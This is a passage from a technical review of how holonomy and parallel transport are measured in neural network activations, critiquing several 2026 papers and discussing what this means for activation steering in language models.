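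Measuring loops of several sizes also helps separate real holonomy from noise. Real holonomy around small loops grows in proportion to area, so a log-log plot of the turn against the radius should have a slope of 2. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, found a slope of 2.03 when testing a method for measuring loops in the language model Gemma 2 2B. A turn that stays the same at every radius suggests noise, although loops around the tip of a cone also produce one.

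A method that always returned the identity matrix would pass the tests on flat data and on loops of radius zero. Validation therefore also requires data with known curvature, such as points on a sphere, where transport around a triangle with three right angles should rotate a vector by 90 degrees.

### Gauge-invariant representation holonomy

In *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (ICLR, 2026), Sevetlidis and Pavlidis applied alignment around loops to trained networks. They wanted a measure that could distinguish networks with nearly identical activations on a fixed set of inputs. Such networks might still differ in how their activations turn as an input changes gradually, and this difference might predict how well they withstand corrupted or deliberately misleading images.

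The loops consist of images. Starting from a test image, the researchers find the plane in which its 512 nearest training images vary most and place 12 points on a circle in that plane. They estimate a rotation between the activations for each pair of neighbouring points and multiply the rotations to get the holonomy H. Their score is

h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p),

where I is the identity matrix, p is the number of values in an activation, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if H is the identity and 1 if it reverses every vector.

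"Gauge" in the title refers to the choice of activation coordinates. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis prove that rotating the coordinates doesn't change the score. The same holds for any invertible linear change if one first *whitens* the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions over a pool of inputs. This addresses the objection that a network's behaviour doesn't single out any coordinates, though the score then depends on the pool. In their experiments they only rescaled each coordinate separately, so the proof for general linear changes doesn't apply to the reported scores.

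The comparison covers four ways of training a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack in the table makes one small change to each image, meant to make the network misclassify it.

| Training method | Score h | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.46 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.4% | 36.5% | 57.1% |
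| Softened labels | 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.3% | 34.8% | 58.3% |
| Blended images | 3.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 74.1% | 22.5% | 49.5% |
| Training on attacked images | 4.74 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.2% | 67.9% | 12.0% |

Across the four averages, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy under attack and −0.96 with accuracy on corrupted images. Both correlations depend mostly on the last row. Without it, the correlation with accuracy under attack falls to 0.27, and three points are too few to establish a correlation. The network in that row has an accuracy of 12% on clean images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, but 68% under attack, so something probably went wrong in training or testing it.

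Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also analysed the 20 individual training runs. When they controlled for accuracy on clean images, the score's correlations with accuracy under two kinds of attack fell from about 0.8 to between 0.22 and 0.28, and its correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was close to zero. None of the corresponding regression effects was statistically significant. The robustness results are therefore weak even if the score measures what it should.

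### Checking the estimator by hand

For each step of the loop, the printed algorithm computes the midpoint of the activations at the step's two ends. It finds the k activations in the pool nearest to this midpoint and subtracts a common centre from them. It uses the resulting list of points as both X, the cloud at the start of the step, and Y, the cloud at its end. The paper states X = Y in both the main text and the algorithm. The algorithm then reduces both clouds to the q directions in which they vary most and looks for the rotation that best turns one into the other.

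Nothing needs turning, because the clouds are identical. A small example confirms this. Take three centred points in the plane, (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and use them as both X and Y. The matrix for the Procrustes step is

XᵀY = XᵀX, with rows (6, 3) and (3, 2).

The best rotation by an angle θ is the one that maximises

(6 + 2) cos θ + (3 − 3) sin θ = 8 cos θ,

so θ is zero. The sine term vanishes because XᵀX is always symmetric. If Y were a copy of X turned by 10 degrees, the matrix would not be symmetric and the answer would be 10 degrees.

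The same argument works in any dimension. A matrix XᵀX has a decomposition UΣUᵀ with the same U on both sides, so the best rotation is UUᵀ, the identity. The weights in the paper's main text don't change this. If the points don't span all q directions, other rotations fit equally well, but none fits better. The product around the loop is therefore the identity and the score is zero for any network and any loop.

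Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this argument to prove that a linear network has no holonomy. The proof requires only that X = Y, although they present the result as a property of linear networks. The invariance results hold for the same trivial reason, since the identity matrix remains the identity in any coordinates.

### The reported values

The reported scores are not exactly zero. MNIST, which appears in the table, is a collection of handwritten digits.

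| Setting | Score h |
|---|---|
| MNIST, first hidden layer, loop of radius 0.10 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, second group of layers, loop of radius 0.10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network with its nonlinear parts removed | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, loop of radius zero | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, loops of radius 0.001 to 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, nearly shift-equivariant network | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| MNIST, aliased network | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
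| MNIST, separate neighbours at the two ends of each step | 0.222 |

Most of these scores look like rounding errors. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation, and the algorithm multiplies 12 large matrices. For an activation with 512 values, a score of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a turn of about a thousandth of a degree in a single plane. The linear network and the loop of radius zero should both score exactly zero, but their scores are about half those of the ordinary loops. Loops of small positive radius score slightly lower than the loop of radius zero.

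The scores also grow too slowly to be proportional to area. For the first hidden layer on MNIST, holonomy proportional to area would make the score 25 times larger at a radius of 0.10 than at 0.02, a rise of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. The fitted line rises by only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis expected linear growth because they had proved that the score shrinks at least in proportion to the radius, but that result only sets an upper limit, which a score of zero would also satisfy.

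Rounding error could produce the differences between training methods. Its size depends on how the activations are distributed, which training changes, so it may differ consistently between kinds of network. A consistent difference between networks therefore isn't evidence of holonomy.

The score of 0.222 has a different explanation. In that test, the researchers chose neighbours separately at the two ends of each step, so X and Y were no longer the same. Procrustes alignment pairs each row of X with the row in the same position in Y. With separate lists, paired rows may contain activations for unrelated images, which makes the best rotation between them close to arbitrary. If every step used nearly the same 64 directions out of 512, the paper's default number for MNIST, a random rotation within them would score about 0.25, close to the reported value.

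Singer and Wu also use separate neighbours at the two ends, but they avoid this problem because they use each set only to estimate a tangent space and then compare the two frames. The neighbours in one set don't have to correspond to those in the other. Another fix would be to keep the same images at both ends but change each by the same small step along the loop before computing Y. The two clouds would then differ if the network responds differently at the two ends.

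The aliased network's result is the hardest to explain. The experiment measured two small networks as one digit moved a pixel at a time around a square. The first network was built so that shifting the image only shifts its activations. The second, the aliased network, used zero padding at the edges and a pooling step that distorts small shifts (aliasing). It scored about 360 times higher than the first, as one would expect if the method worked, but the printed algorithm should give zero for both.

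Rounding might still be the cause. If the neighbours vary tens of thousands of times less in some directions than in others, the decomposition can't determine the weak directions precisely, and small rounding errors become much larger rotations. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic would be a simple test, because it would shrink rounding errors by a factor of several hundred million but leave real holonomy unchanged.

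The researchers' code may instead differ from the printed algorithm. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say they are releasing their code and settings, but the paper doesn't link to them. The conference listing for *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* contains only the abstract.

Resolving several discrepancies within the paper would also require the code. The main text gives 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the linear network, about 35 times less than the value in the appendix. In the main text, whitening each neighbourhood separately raises the score by 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, but in the appendix the score falls from 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The text also reports that allowing reflections raises the score by 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, while the appendix shows no change. The appendix table for the test of rotated coordinates has no numbers.

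## Holonomy measured in language models

In 2026, Javidnia and Richards reported holonomy in language models, though neither steered a model. They used different methods from the one Sevetlidis and Pavlidis applied to image classifiers. In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) multiplied estimated rotations around loops of activation clusters. The score mostly measures how far two estimates of transport disagree, and it would be zero even on a sphere if both estimates were perfect. Richards carried vectors around tiny circles and found a turn that behaves like real holonomy. However, this is the holonomy of a flat disc after the next layer has bent it, and the formula for the angle exaggerates the turn when the layer stretches the disc unevenly.

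### Loops on a graph of clusters

Javidnia asked whether a single list of meaningful directions can describe a layer for every kind of text. If carrying a direction through other contexts and back changes it, no single list can be consistent. Path dependence causes the same problem for a steering vector.

The data are about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, recorded as the model processed encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. Javidnia grouped them into 128 clusters, linked each cluster to its nearest neighbours, and used principal component analysis to find a basis of 32 perpendicular unit vectors for each cluster c. These vectors are the columns of a matrix B_c.

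For each link from a cluster u to a cluster v, Javidnia estimated the transport in two ways. One compares the two bases:

P = polar(B_vᵀB_u),

where polar stands for the nearest matrix that preserves lengths. This is the Procrustes alignment that Singer and Wu use. The other estimate uses activations near the border, meaning those whose two nearest cluster centres are u and v. Each of them has 32 coordinates in either basis. A ridge regression, which is a linear fit with a small penalty on large coefficients, predicts the coordinates in v from those in u. If T is the fitted matrix, the second estimate is Q = polar(T).

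Javidnia combined the two into g = PᵀQ, multiplied these matrices around a loop of clusters to get h, and calculated the score

D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k),

with k = 32. The largest connected part of the graph had 90 clusters and 84 independent loops, and their average score was 0.554.

Some of the regressions were ill-conditioned, so small errors in the data could change the estimated transport a lot. Dropping the worst links lowered the average score to 0.456 but left only 17 loops. Javidnia concludes that poor links inflate the apparent curvature. That is plausible, but dropping links made the graph much sparser, so the average may also have fallen because the set of loops changed.

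### Two estimates of the same transport

The matrix Q converts coordinates in cluster u into coordinates in cluster v, and Pᵀ converts them back. So g maps u coordinates to u coordinates, while the next matrix in the loop maps v coordinates to v coordinates. Multiplying them mixes coordinates from different bases.

This matters because the bases are partly arbitrary. Suppose one changes the basis in every cluster, and let U_u be the length-preserving matrix that converts old coordinates in u into new ones. Then P becomes U_vPU_uᵀ, Q becomes U_vQU_uᵀ, and

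g becomes (U_vPU_uᵀ)ᵀ(U_vQU_uᵀ) = U_u g U_uᵀ.

Javidnia's proof that the score doesn't depend on the bases assumes that g becomes U_v g U_uᵀ when the bases change. The matrices U from neighbouring links would cancel around the loop under that rule, but they don't under the correct one, so the score depends on the bases.

In a loop of three clusters with two-dimensional bases, if each g is a rotation by 10 degrees, their product is a rotation by 30 degrees and the score is 0.37. Principal component analysis doesn't determine the signs of its basis vectors, so reversing one vector in one cluster gives an equally valid basis. That cluster's g then rotates by 10 degrees in the opposite direction. The product is then a rotation by 10 degrees and the score falls to 0.12, although the activations are the same.

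The score can also be zero even when there is real holonomy. If both estimates were perfect, P and Q would be equal, every g would be the identity, and the score would be zero on any surface, even for the triangle on the sphere that turns a vector by 90 degrees.

What makes the two estimates differ is how well the 32 directions describe the border. Ignoring the small penalty, the regression gives

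T = B_vᵀΣB_u (B_uᵀΣB_u)⁻¹,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the border activations x. Each activation has a part within the 32 directions of cluster u and a part outside them. If the two parts are uncorrelated, T reduces to B_vᵀB_u, so Q equals P. The matrix g therefore reflects correlations with whatever the 32 directions leave out. Bending can cause such correlations, but so can simply keeping too few directions.

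An average of 0.554 is about what we would expect if the disagreements on different links had unrelated orientations. Because h preserves lengths, D² = 1 − tr(h)/k, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single link, the same formula gives an average disagreement of about 0.285. If the orientations are unrelated, the expected values of tr/k multiply across links, so four links give a score of about 0.54 and five give about 0.59.

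The loop scores also rise and fall with the disagreements on single links. The last column of the table gives Javidnia's measure of that disagreement, ‖Q − P‖/(2√k).

| Layer of Llama 3.2 3B | Average loop score | Median disagreement on a link |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.668 | 0.262 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.214 |
| 12 | 0.430 | 0.162 |
| 16 | 0.554 | 0.206 |
| 20 | 0.607 | 0.208 |
| 24 | 0.588 | 0.225 |

The loop scores and link scores have a correlation of 0.95. Javidnia takes this as a sign that the geometry changes with depth. A simpler explanation is that the loop score is mainly an accumulation of the link scores.

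### The spanning-tree check and the random bases

Javidnia offers two checks that the loop scores are meaningful. One uses a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the clusters without forming a loop. Choosing a suitable matrix for each cluster makes g the identity on every link of the tree. Each remaining link forms exactly one loop with the tree, and its adjusted matrix should equal the product around that loop. The two agree to about one part in a million, which Javidnia takes as evidence that holonomy is not an artefact of coordinates.

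The agreement is an algebraic identity because all the intermediate matrices cancel. Any set of length-preserving matrices would pass the check, including random ones, so it tests only the program's arithmetic, not the language model.

The other check replaces each cluster's basis with 32 random perpendicular directions. The spanning-tree check still succeeds, as it must. The average loop score rises to 1.002 and the highest to 1.045. Scores above 1 are possible because the maximum is √2, reached when h reverses every vector, and not 1 as the paper states. A random rotation in 32 dimensions typically scores very close to 1, so the random bases scored as expected by chance.

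This shows that P and Q agree better with the real bases than with meaningless ones, but it doesn't show that their disagreement is holonomy. It also doesn't test whether the score is independent of the choice of basis, as claimed, because the random bases span different subspaces. A proper test would mix the 32 vectors in each basis without changing their span, which should leave a valid score unchanged.

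The results are otherwise stable. Five random seeds gave averages between 0.545 and 0.558, and using 64 or 256 clusters gave values between 0.537 and 0.576. At the same layer, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 0.690 and Gemma 2 2B scored 0.546. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but its stability doesn't fix the problem with the definition.

A fairly easy repair is to multiply only the matrices Q, or only the matrices P, around each loop. Either product depends only on the basis at the starting cluster, and its score doesn't depend on any basis. Javidnia has already calculated all the matrices. The results could still contain a lot of estimation error because the bases are 32-dimensional and the clusters cover every kind of text, so they would need the flat synthetic data described earlier as a control.

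### A disc bent by the next layer

Richards calculated transport from the network's derivatives rather than estimating it from samples. The calculation used Gemma 2 2B and started from an activation h from layer 12, at the last token of a 64-token Wikipedia passage. Richards chose two directions, d₁ and d₂, and drew a circle in the plane they span, with radius ρ equal to 0.6% of the length of h. Layer 13 maps each point to a new activation, which turns the flat disc inside the circle into a slightly curved patch.

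Let E be the matrix with columns d₁ and d₂, and let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of layer 13 at the i-th point of the circle. The two columns of JᵢE are then tangent to the patch. A step from one point to the next uses the matrix

Sᵢ = (Jᵢ₊₁E)⁺ JᵢE,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which solves a least-squares problem. In words, Sᵢ takes a tangent vector at one point, finds the closest vector in the next tangent plane, and gives its coordinates there. This is the step-and-project algorithm without the rescaling.

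Multiplying all the steps gives a 2 × 2 matrix T, which would be the identity if the patch were intrinsically flat. Richards calculated the turn from Δ = T − I as

θ = ½(Δ₂₁ − Δ₁₂)

and divided its absolute value by the area ρ²√det M, where M = (JE)ᵀJE is the pullback metric on the plane. (The missing factor of π makes no difference to comparisons.) The result is the holonomy per unit area, an estimate of the patch's intrinsic curvature.

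The turn grew with the area of the loop, as real holonomy should. Richards measured eight loops at half, one and two times the usual radius. The pooled slope of log turn against log radius was 2.03, and the slopes for single loops ranged from 1.989 to 2.005. The experiment used only four starting activations, but the result is the best evidence so far of measurable holonomy inside a language model.

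The turn exists only because the method keeps the vector in the plane of d₁ and d₂. Layer 13 has 2,304 numbers at its output, as many as at its input, and Richards measured lengths at the output in the ordinary flat way. A layer of this kind adds its result to its input, so its Jacobian is normally invertible. The pullback metric on the full 2,304-dimensional space is then flat as well. A vector that may leave the plane can be carried from x to y by

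J(y)⁻¹J(x),

and the result is the same by every route, because the Jacobians at intermediate points cancel. The patch has holonomy in the same way that a globe does in a flat room.

Which of the two rules applies to steering depends on whether there is a reason to stay in the plane. If real activations varied mainly along d₁ and d₂, the plane would be part of the representation manifold and leaving it would be a mistake. Richards's experiment doesn't show that they do, and ordinary steering vectors don't generally lie in such planes.

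### Active and inactive features

The main experiment tested whether holonomy is greater in planes that carry meaning in the model. Richards used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These directions are called features, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A typical activation is approximated with about 82 of the roughly 16,000 features.

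At each of 390 activations, Richards compared three kinds of plane. An active plane contains the directions of two strongly active features, a mixed plane contains those of one active and one inactive feature, and a random plane contains two random directions. Richards predicted that active planes would have more holonomy than mixed ones, and fixed this prediction, the analysis and the smallest effect that would count (a 25% change) before looking at the measurements.

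Active planes instead had 26% less holonomy per unit area than mixed planes, with a 95% interval from 14% to 36% less. On the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, the difference was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. The difference remained after adjustment for the angle between d₁ and d₂ and for how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations on the loop.

The active planes contain the strongest features, and the mixed planes contain a feature that the model isn't using at that point. Strength and use could therefore explain the difference in holonomy as well as meaning could, so Richards doesn't conclude that meaning reduces holonomy.

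The loops also don't surround real activations. To compare planes fairly, Richards shifted each loop's centre until the activation's component in the plane had a standard size. The median shift was 10.6 loop radii for active planes and 13.9 for mixed ones, or about 6% and 8% of the activation's length. The difference between the shifts explained less than 1% of the variation in the holonomy gap, so it is unlikely to be the gap's main cause. But the measurements were taken at constructed points that text may never produce. Random planes needed even larger shifts, so Richards drew no conclusion from them.

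### The angle formula

The formula for θ is correct only if layer 13 maps d₁ and d₂ to perpendicular vectors of equal length. This is because T acts on coordinates in the frame formed by Jd₁ and Jd₂, and a rotation has a different matrix in a frame whose vectors are not perpendicular or differ in length.

Suppose the images are perpendicular but Jd₁ has length 3 and Jd₂ has length 1. A vector with coordinates (a, b) then has components 3a and b along the two axes. Rotating it by a small angle φ changes these components to 3a − φb and b + 3φa. Dividing by the lengths of the frame vectors gives the new coordinates, a − φb/3 and b + 3φa. So Δ₂₁ is 3φ, Δ₁₂ is −φ/3, and the formula gives 1.67φ instead of φ.

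For a general frame, write m₁₁, m₁₂ and m₂₂ for the entries of M. A small turn by φ gives a matrix Δ with rows

(φ/√det M)(−m₁₂, −m₂₂) and (φ/√det M)(m₁₁, m₁₂),

so the formula returns

θ = φ · tr(M) / (2√det M).

The factor is 1 when the frame is even and larger in every other case.

| Ratio of the image lengths (perpendicular images) | Reported turn divided by true turn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
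| 2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 5.05 |

Images of equal length that aren't perpendicular have a similar effect. When the angle between them is 30 degrees, the reported turn is twice the true one.

Richards's precautions don't remove this factor. The adjustment for the angle between d₁ and d₂ uses their directions before layer 13 acts on them. Richards excluded planes in which det M was below 0.413, but images with lengths 5 and 0.5 would easily pass that cutoff and inflate the turn fivefold. The problem can't be detected from the slope of 2 either, because the factor is the same for small and large circles.

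An inflation factor 34% higher in mixed planes than in active ones would produce the whole reported difference. For example, layer 13 could stretch the active planes evenly but stretch one direction in the mixed planes 2.2 times as much as the other. This is plausible because the layer may well respond differently to a feature that is in use and one that isn't. But the inflation could equally be greater in the active planes, and the true difference would then be larger than 26%. Richards already calculates M, so multiplying each reported turn by 2√det M/tr(M) should correct for the inflation and show the true difference.

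### Shear or an uneven frame

After the main analysis, Richards checked whether T also contained stretching and shearing. At the same 390 activations, differences in the overall distortion ‖T − I‖ between active and mixed planes accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the holonomy gap. Richards therefore treats shear as a possible explanation of the result, or as part of what the method measures.

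An uneven frame can make a pure rotation look like shear. In the example with lengths 3 and 1, the symmetric part of Δ, which Richards interprets as stretch and shear, has off-diagonal entries of 1.33φ, even though the vector has only turned without changing length. The uneven frame causes both this apparent shear and the formula's error, so a nonzero symmetric part is as much a reason to doubt the computed angle as to doubt the transport.

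The 39.5% overstates the role of shear, however, because the overall distortion includes the reported turn itself:

‖T − I‖² = 2θ² + ‖symmetric part‖².

Some association with the holonomy gap is therefore automatic. The symmetric part alone accounted for 14.5% of the variation, and a more cautious confidence interval for its effect included zero. There may also be some real shrinkage, because the method projects without rescaling. It would also grow with the square of the radius but fall as the number of steps increased.

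The regression's slope and R² imply that the distortion typically differs between the two planes by about 0.00008, which suggests turns of a few thousandths of a degree. If the area law still held for a circle ten times as wide, with a radius of 6% of the activation's length, that circle would turn a vector by a few tenths of a degree. Differences of that size between routes would hardly matter for steering, but the law may fail over longer distances, and other layers may bend their inputs more.

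### A connection built from sampling error

Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, constructs a connection by hand instead of estimating one. The idea is that a language model loses information when two next tokens are almost equally likely and it has to pick one. Let z be the final activation, v₁ and v₂ the embedding vectors of the two likeliest tokens, and p₁ and p₂ their probabilities. When z moves by a small amount μ, the connection rotates an activation y from an earlier layer by

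A = 4p₁p₂ [(μ·v₂)(z∧v₁) − (μ·v₁)(z∧v₂)],

where z∧v stands for a small rotation in the plane of z and v. The factor 4p₁p₂ is 1 when each token has a probability of one half and 0 when the model is certain. Transport around a small loop near z then gives a holonomy matrix H, and the change Hy − y serves as a measure of uncertainty that has a direction.

Modenbach tested this on chess problems. In 4,000 cases, swapping the two most likely tokens at one point changed the model's final recommended move. The changes Hy − y in Qwen2.5-32B formed groups associated with different parts of the board, while random rotations of the same size produced none. Across five kinds of piece, a related measure rose with the piece's value (rank correlation 0.90). Modenbach held out Mistral-Small-24B as an independent test and describes its result as similar, but reports a correlation of −0.90 for it.

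The groups in Qwen suggest that the construction captures something about how the model represents the board. They don't show that the network carries activations by this rule, and other rules might reveal similar groups. Modenbach also declines to transport an activation from one generated token to the next, because the path would pass through states that the model never produced. The same objection applies to carrying a steering vector between distant activations.

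### The missing test of transported steering

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that parallel-transports a steering vector from one activation to another in a language model and measures the effect on the model's output. Richards states that the study measures geometry and not behaviour, and Javidnia lists tests on practical tasks as future work.

The closest experiment uses sentence embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar systems use to compare texts. Freenor and Alvarez (2026), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, wanted to predict how an embedding changes when one negates the sentence, makes it conditional or makes it more polite. The embeddings have length one, so they lie on a sphere. For a sentence n and its changed version v, the change is the tangent vector Log(n, v). A rotation R(n) takes n to a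 fixed reference point, and the researchers use it to bring all the changes there. Their average is

p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) Log(nᵢ, vᵢ),

where M is the number of sentence pairs. To edit a new sentence n*, they rotate p back and follow the geodesic:

v* = Exp(n*, R(n*)ᵀp).

If R(n) rotates only the plane that contains n and the reference point, this is exactly parallel transport along a great circle. Computational anatomy uses the same convention, with the reference point as the template.

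Freenor and Alvarez tested three embedding models in seven languages, often learning p in one language and applying it in another. For negation, the average cosine between the predicted and the true embedding was 0.788, ranging from 0.686 to 0.918 across models and languages. These scores are hard to interpret without the cosine before any edit, which may already be high because a sentence and its negation share most of their words. The two baselines are a mean difference vector and a single Procrustes rotation, and neither gives the score for an unedited embedding.

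The reference point is a coordinate axis, with no special relation to the sentences. The average embedding would usually be a better choice, because paths routed through it are shorter. The experiment also can't show whether the transported change would alter a model's behaviour, because an embedding model produces no text.

Experiments that measure a language model's behaviour omit some other part of a holonomy test. Dual steering, from Park and colleagues, amounts to mixture transport at the final layer and has measured effects on Gemma's output, but mixture transport is flat, so the result doesn't depend on the path. Wurgaft and colleagues compared different paths between two activations but didn't transport a steering vector along them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* moves activations on a sphere and tests the resulting answers, but it calculates a new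 direction at each activation from nearby examples instead of transporting one.

Steering vectors can also be transferred between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes linear maps fitted from one model's activations to another's. Truthfulness vectors mapped into a Qwen model had 64% and 69% of the effect of Qwen's own vector, depending on the source, and those mapped into Gemma had 44% and 53%. Directions used only to read a concept kept roughly 80% to 100% of their accuracy above chance, so a mapped direction can still identify a concept well after losing much of its power to change behaviour. The paper also fits a Procrustes map, which preserves lengths as parallel transport does, but uses it only for reading.

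The normal distributions that Sarfati and colleagues used would suit a direct test, because the correct output is known. Suppose we find the activation-space vector that raises the mean m by 1 at m = 300 and standard deviation s = 50, then carry it to m = 700 and s = 100. If we take the metric from the model's outputs and assume those outputs are exactly normal, we can calculate what each rule would do there.

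| Rule and route | Change in m | Change in s |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | 4 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1 | −4 |
| Levi-Civita, changing m first and then s | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Levi-Civita, changing s first and then m | −1.9 | −0.4 |

A vector meant to raise the mean would lower it if transported along one of the Levi-Civita routes. None of the rules has exactly the intended effect, though the exponential rule's result needs only a smaller step to achieve it.

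The metric that the sheet inherits from activation space could give quite different results, and theory alone can't be used to predict them without a fitted sheet. An experiment would have to carry the vector along both routes, add each result to activations at the destination, and read the new mean and standard deviation from the model's probabilities. It would also need, as comparisons, the untransported vector, a difference of means measured at the destination, and random vectors of the same length. If the untransported vector worked as well as the transported ones, transport would be unnecessary even on a sheet with measurable holonomy.

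## Steering with a direction at every point instead of transport

If a researcher can calculate a steering direction at the activation being steered, nothing has to be carried there. Instead of h + αv, steering then uses

h + αv(h),

where v(h) is a *direction field*, a rule that assigns a steering direction to every activation. *FineSteer* (2026) gives this general form, with the fixed vector as the case where v(h) is constant. A direction field has no path dependence, because each activation gets one vector however the model reached it. A fixed vector has that property too, so the real question is whether the field points the right way everywhere, and how much data it takes to find out.

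### Following a fitted curve

Besides weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues tested months, letters and ages, with questions such as which letter comes four letters after M. For each, they fitted one curve through the average activations, reduced to their 64 main directions, and a second curve to the model's output probabilities. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they set the activation to each of 50 points in turn, along either the activation curve or a straight line. At each point they measured how far the output was from the curve of natural outputs, and added up these distances over the path.

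The table also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

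The straight path departed from natural outputs 2.6 to 3 times as far as the curved path did. Both paths start and end at the same averages, so they differ only at the points in between. Someone who only wants to turn Tuesday into Friday can jump straight to the Friday average. The straight path is also aimed at the right destination from the start, unlike a steering vector borrowed from another part of the loop, so the experiment provides little evidence about reusing a direction, which is the problem that transport addresses.

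Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted activation curve fairly well for weekdays, months and letters (R² between 0.75 and 0.78) and less well for ages (0.47). Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. This is good evidence of behavioural consistency, since the search used the outputs and not the shape of the activation curve.

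Their most interesting case for transport is two-dimensional. They gave the model a long random walk on a 5 × 5 grid whose squares were named with arbitrary words. The activations formed a sheet shaped roughly like half a sphere, and the researchers fitted a surface with two coordinates to it. Changing one coordinate moved the model's output smoothly along a row or column, with little movement in the other direction. If the sheet is as curved as it looks, parallel transport across it depends on the route. But the fitted coordinates define "one square to the right" at every square without a connection.

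In another test, a small network predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along a straight line produced blurred cars, while steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly uphill. The frames are better evidence here than the match between the two curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, which builds in some of that match.

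A fitted curve works only for concepts whose examples someone can put in order, such as weekdays or ages. For corrigibility, a researcher would first have to grade examples from less to more corrigible, and there may be no single scale for doing so.

The curve also covers only the activations on it, and most activations lie somewhere to the side. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns text-to-image models, handles these by training an encoder e that gives each activation x a position z = e(x) on a learned curve γ. It then adds

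ν(x) = γ(z + α) − γ(z).

This vector is the same for every x if γ is a straight line, but depends on the position z if γ bends. The activation keeps its offset from the curve, x − γ(z), which contains everything about the input that the curve leaves out.

The edit still carries that offset from one place to another, by plain translation. Suppose γ is the unit circle and an activation lies just outside it at (1.1, 0). Moving half a turn adds (−2, 0), so the activation lands at (−0.9, 0), just inside the circle. If "outside" and "inside" represented two values of another concept, the edit would have changed that value too. Calculating the steering direction locally therefore doesn't remove the transport problem for the rest of the activation.

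### A learned geometry without labels

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* trains an encoder so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the distance between the model's corresponding output distributions. The researcher supplies only the list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, without labelled averages or a prescribed order. The encoder's pullback metric then defines lengths in activation space, and a numerical search finds a short path between two activations. The steering direction at any activation is the first step of its path to the target.

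The researchers compared this with a straight path and a labelled curve on the same four tasks. Both baselines end at the same point, so they give the target answer the same final probability. (The departures use a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues.)

| Task | Target probability, baselines | Target probability, learned metric | Departure, straight path | Departure, labelled curve | Departure, learned metric |
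|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.049 | 0.202 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.128 | 0.467 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.138 | 0.785 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The learned metric reached the target more strongly on every task, but its paths were more natural only for weekdays and months. On the age task, its path reached the target without recovering the order of the ages. It passed through just 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the labelled curve.

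The comparison is also unequal, as the paper acknowledges. The learned method replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation, while the baselines changed only the part within 64 directions. When the researchers restricted their own method to those 64 directions, none of the 22 versions they ran beat the straight line. The gain may come from replacing more of the activation rather than from the geometry. The baselines were also oddly weak. Along the labelled curve for weekdays, the model's most likely next word was a day at only 5% of the points, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues saw the days appear in sequence.

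For weekdays, the researchers also calculated the exact metric from the model's outputs. The paths found with this metric differed from the learned ones by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They conclude the encoder is a faithful substitute. But two searches could also agree this closely if neither moved far from a shared starting path. A straight line through all 4,096 numbers would be a useful control for both questions, which the researchers leave to future work.

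### The gradient of a score

Many concepts have labelled examples but no order. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, train a differentiable function s(h) that scores how strongly an activation shows a concept, and steer along its gradient:

v(h) = ∇s(h).

For a small step δ, the score changes by about ∇s(h)·δ, so a step along the gradient raises it more than a step of the same length in any other direction. If s is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the method reduces to steering with a fixed vector. Li and colleagues report that the method gives stronger and more reliable control than fixed vectors across several models and tasks.

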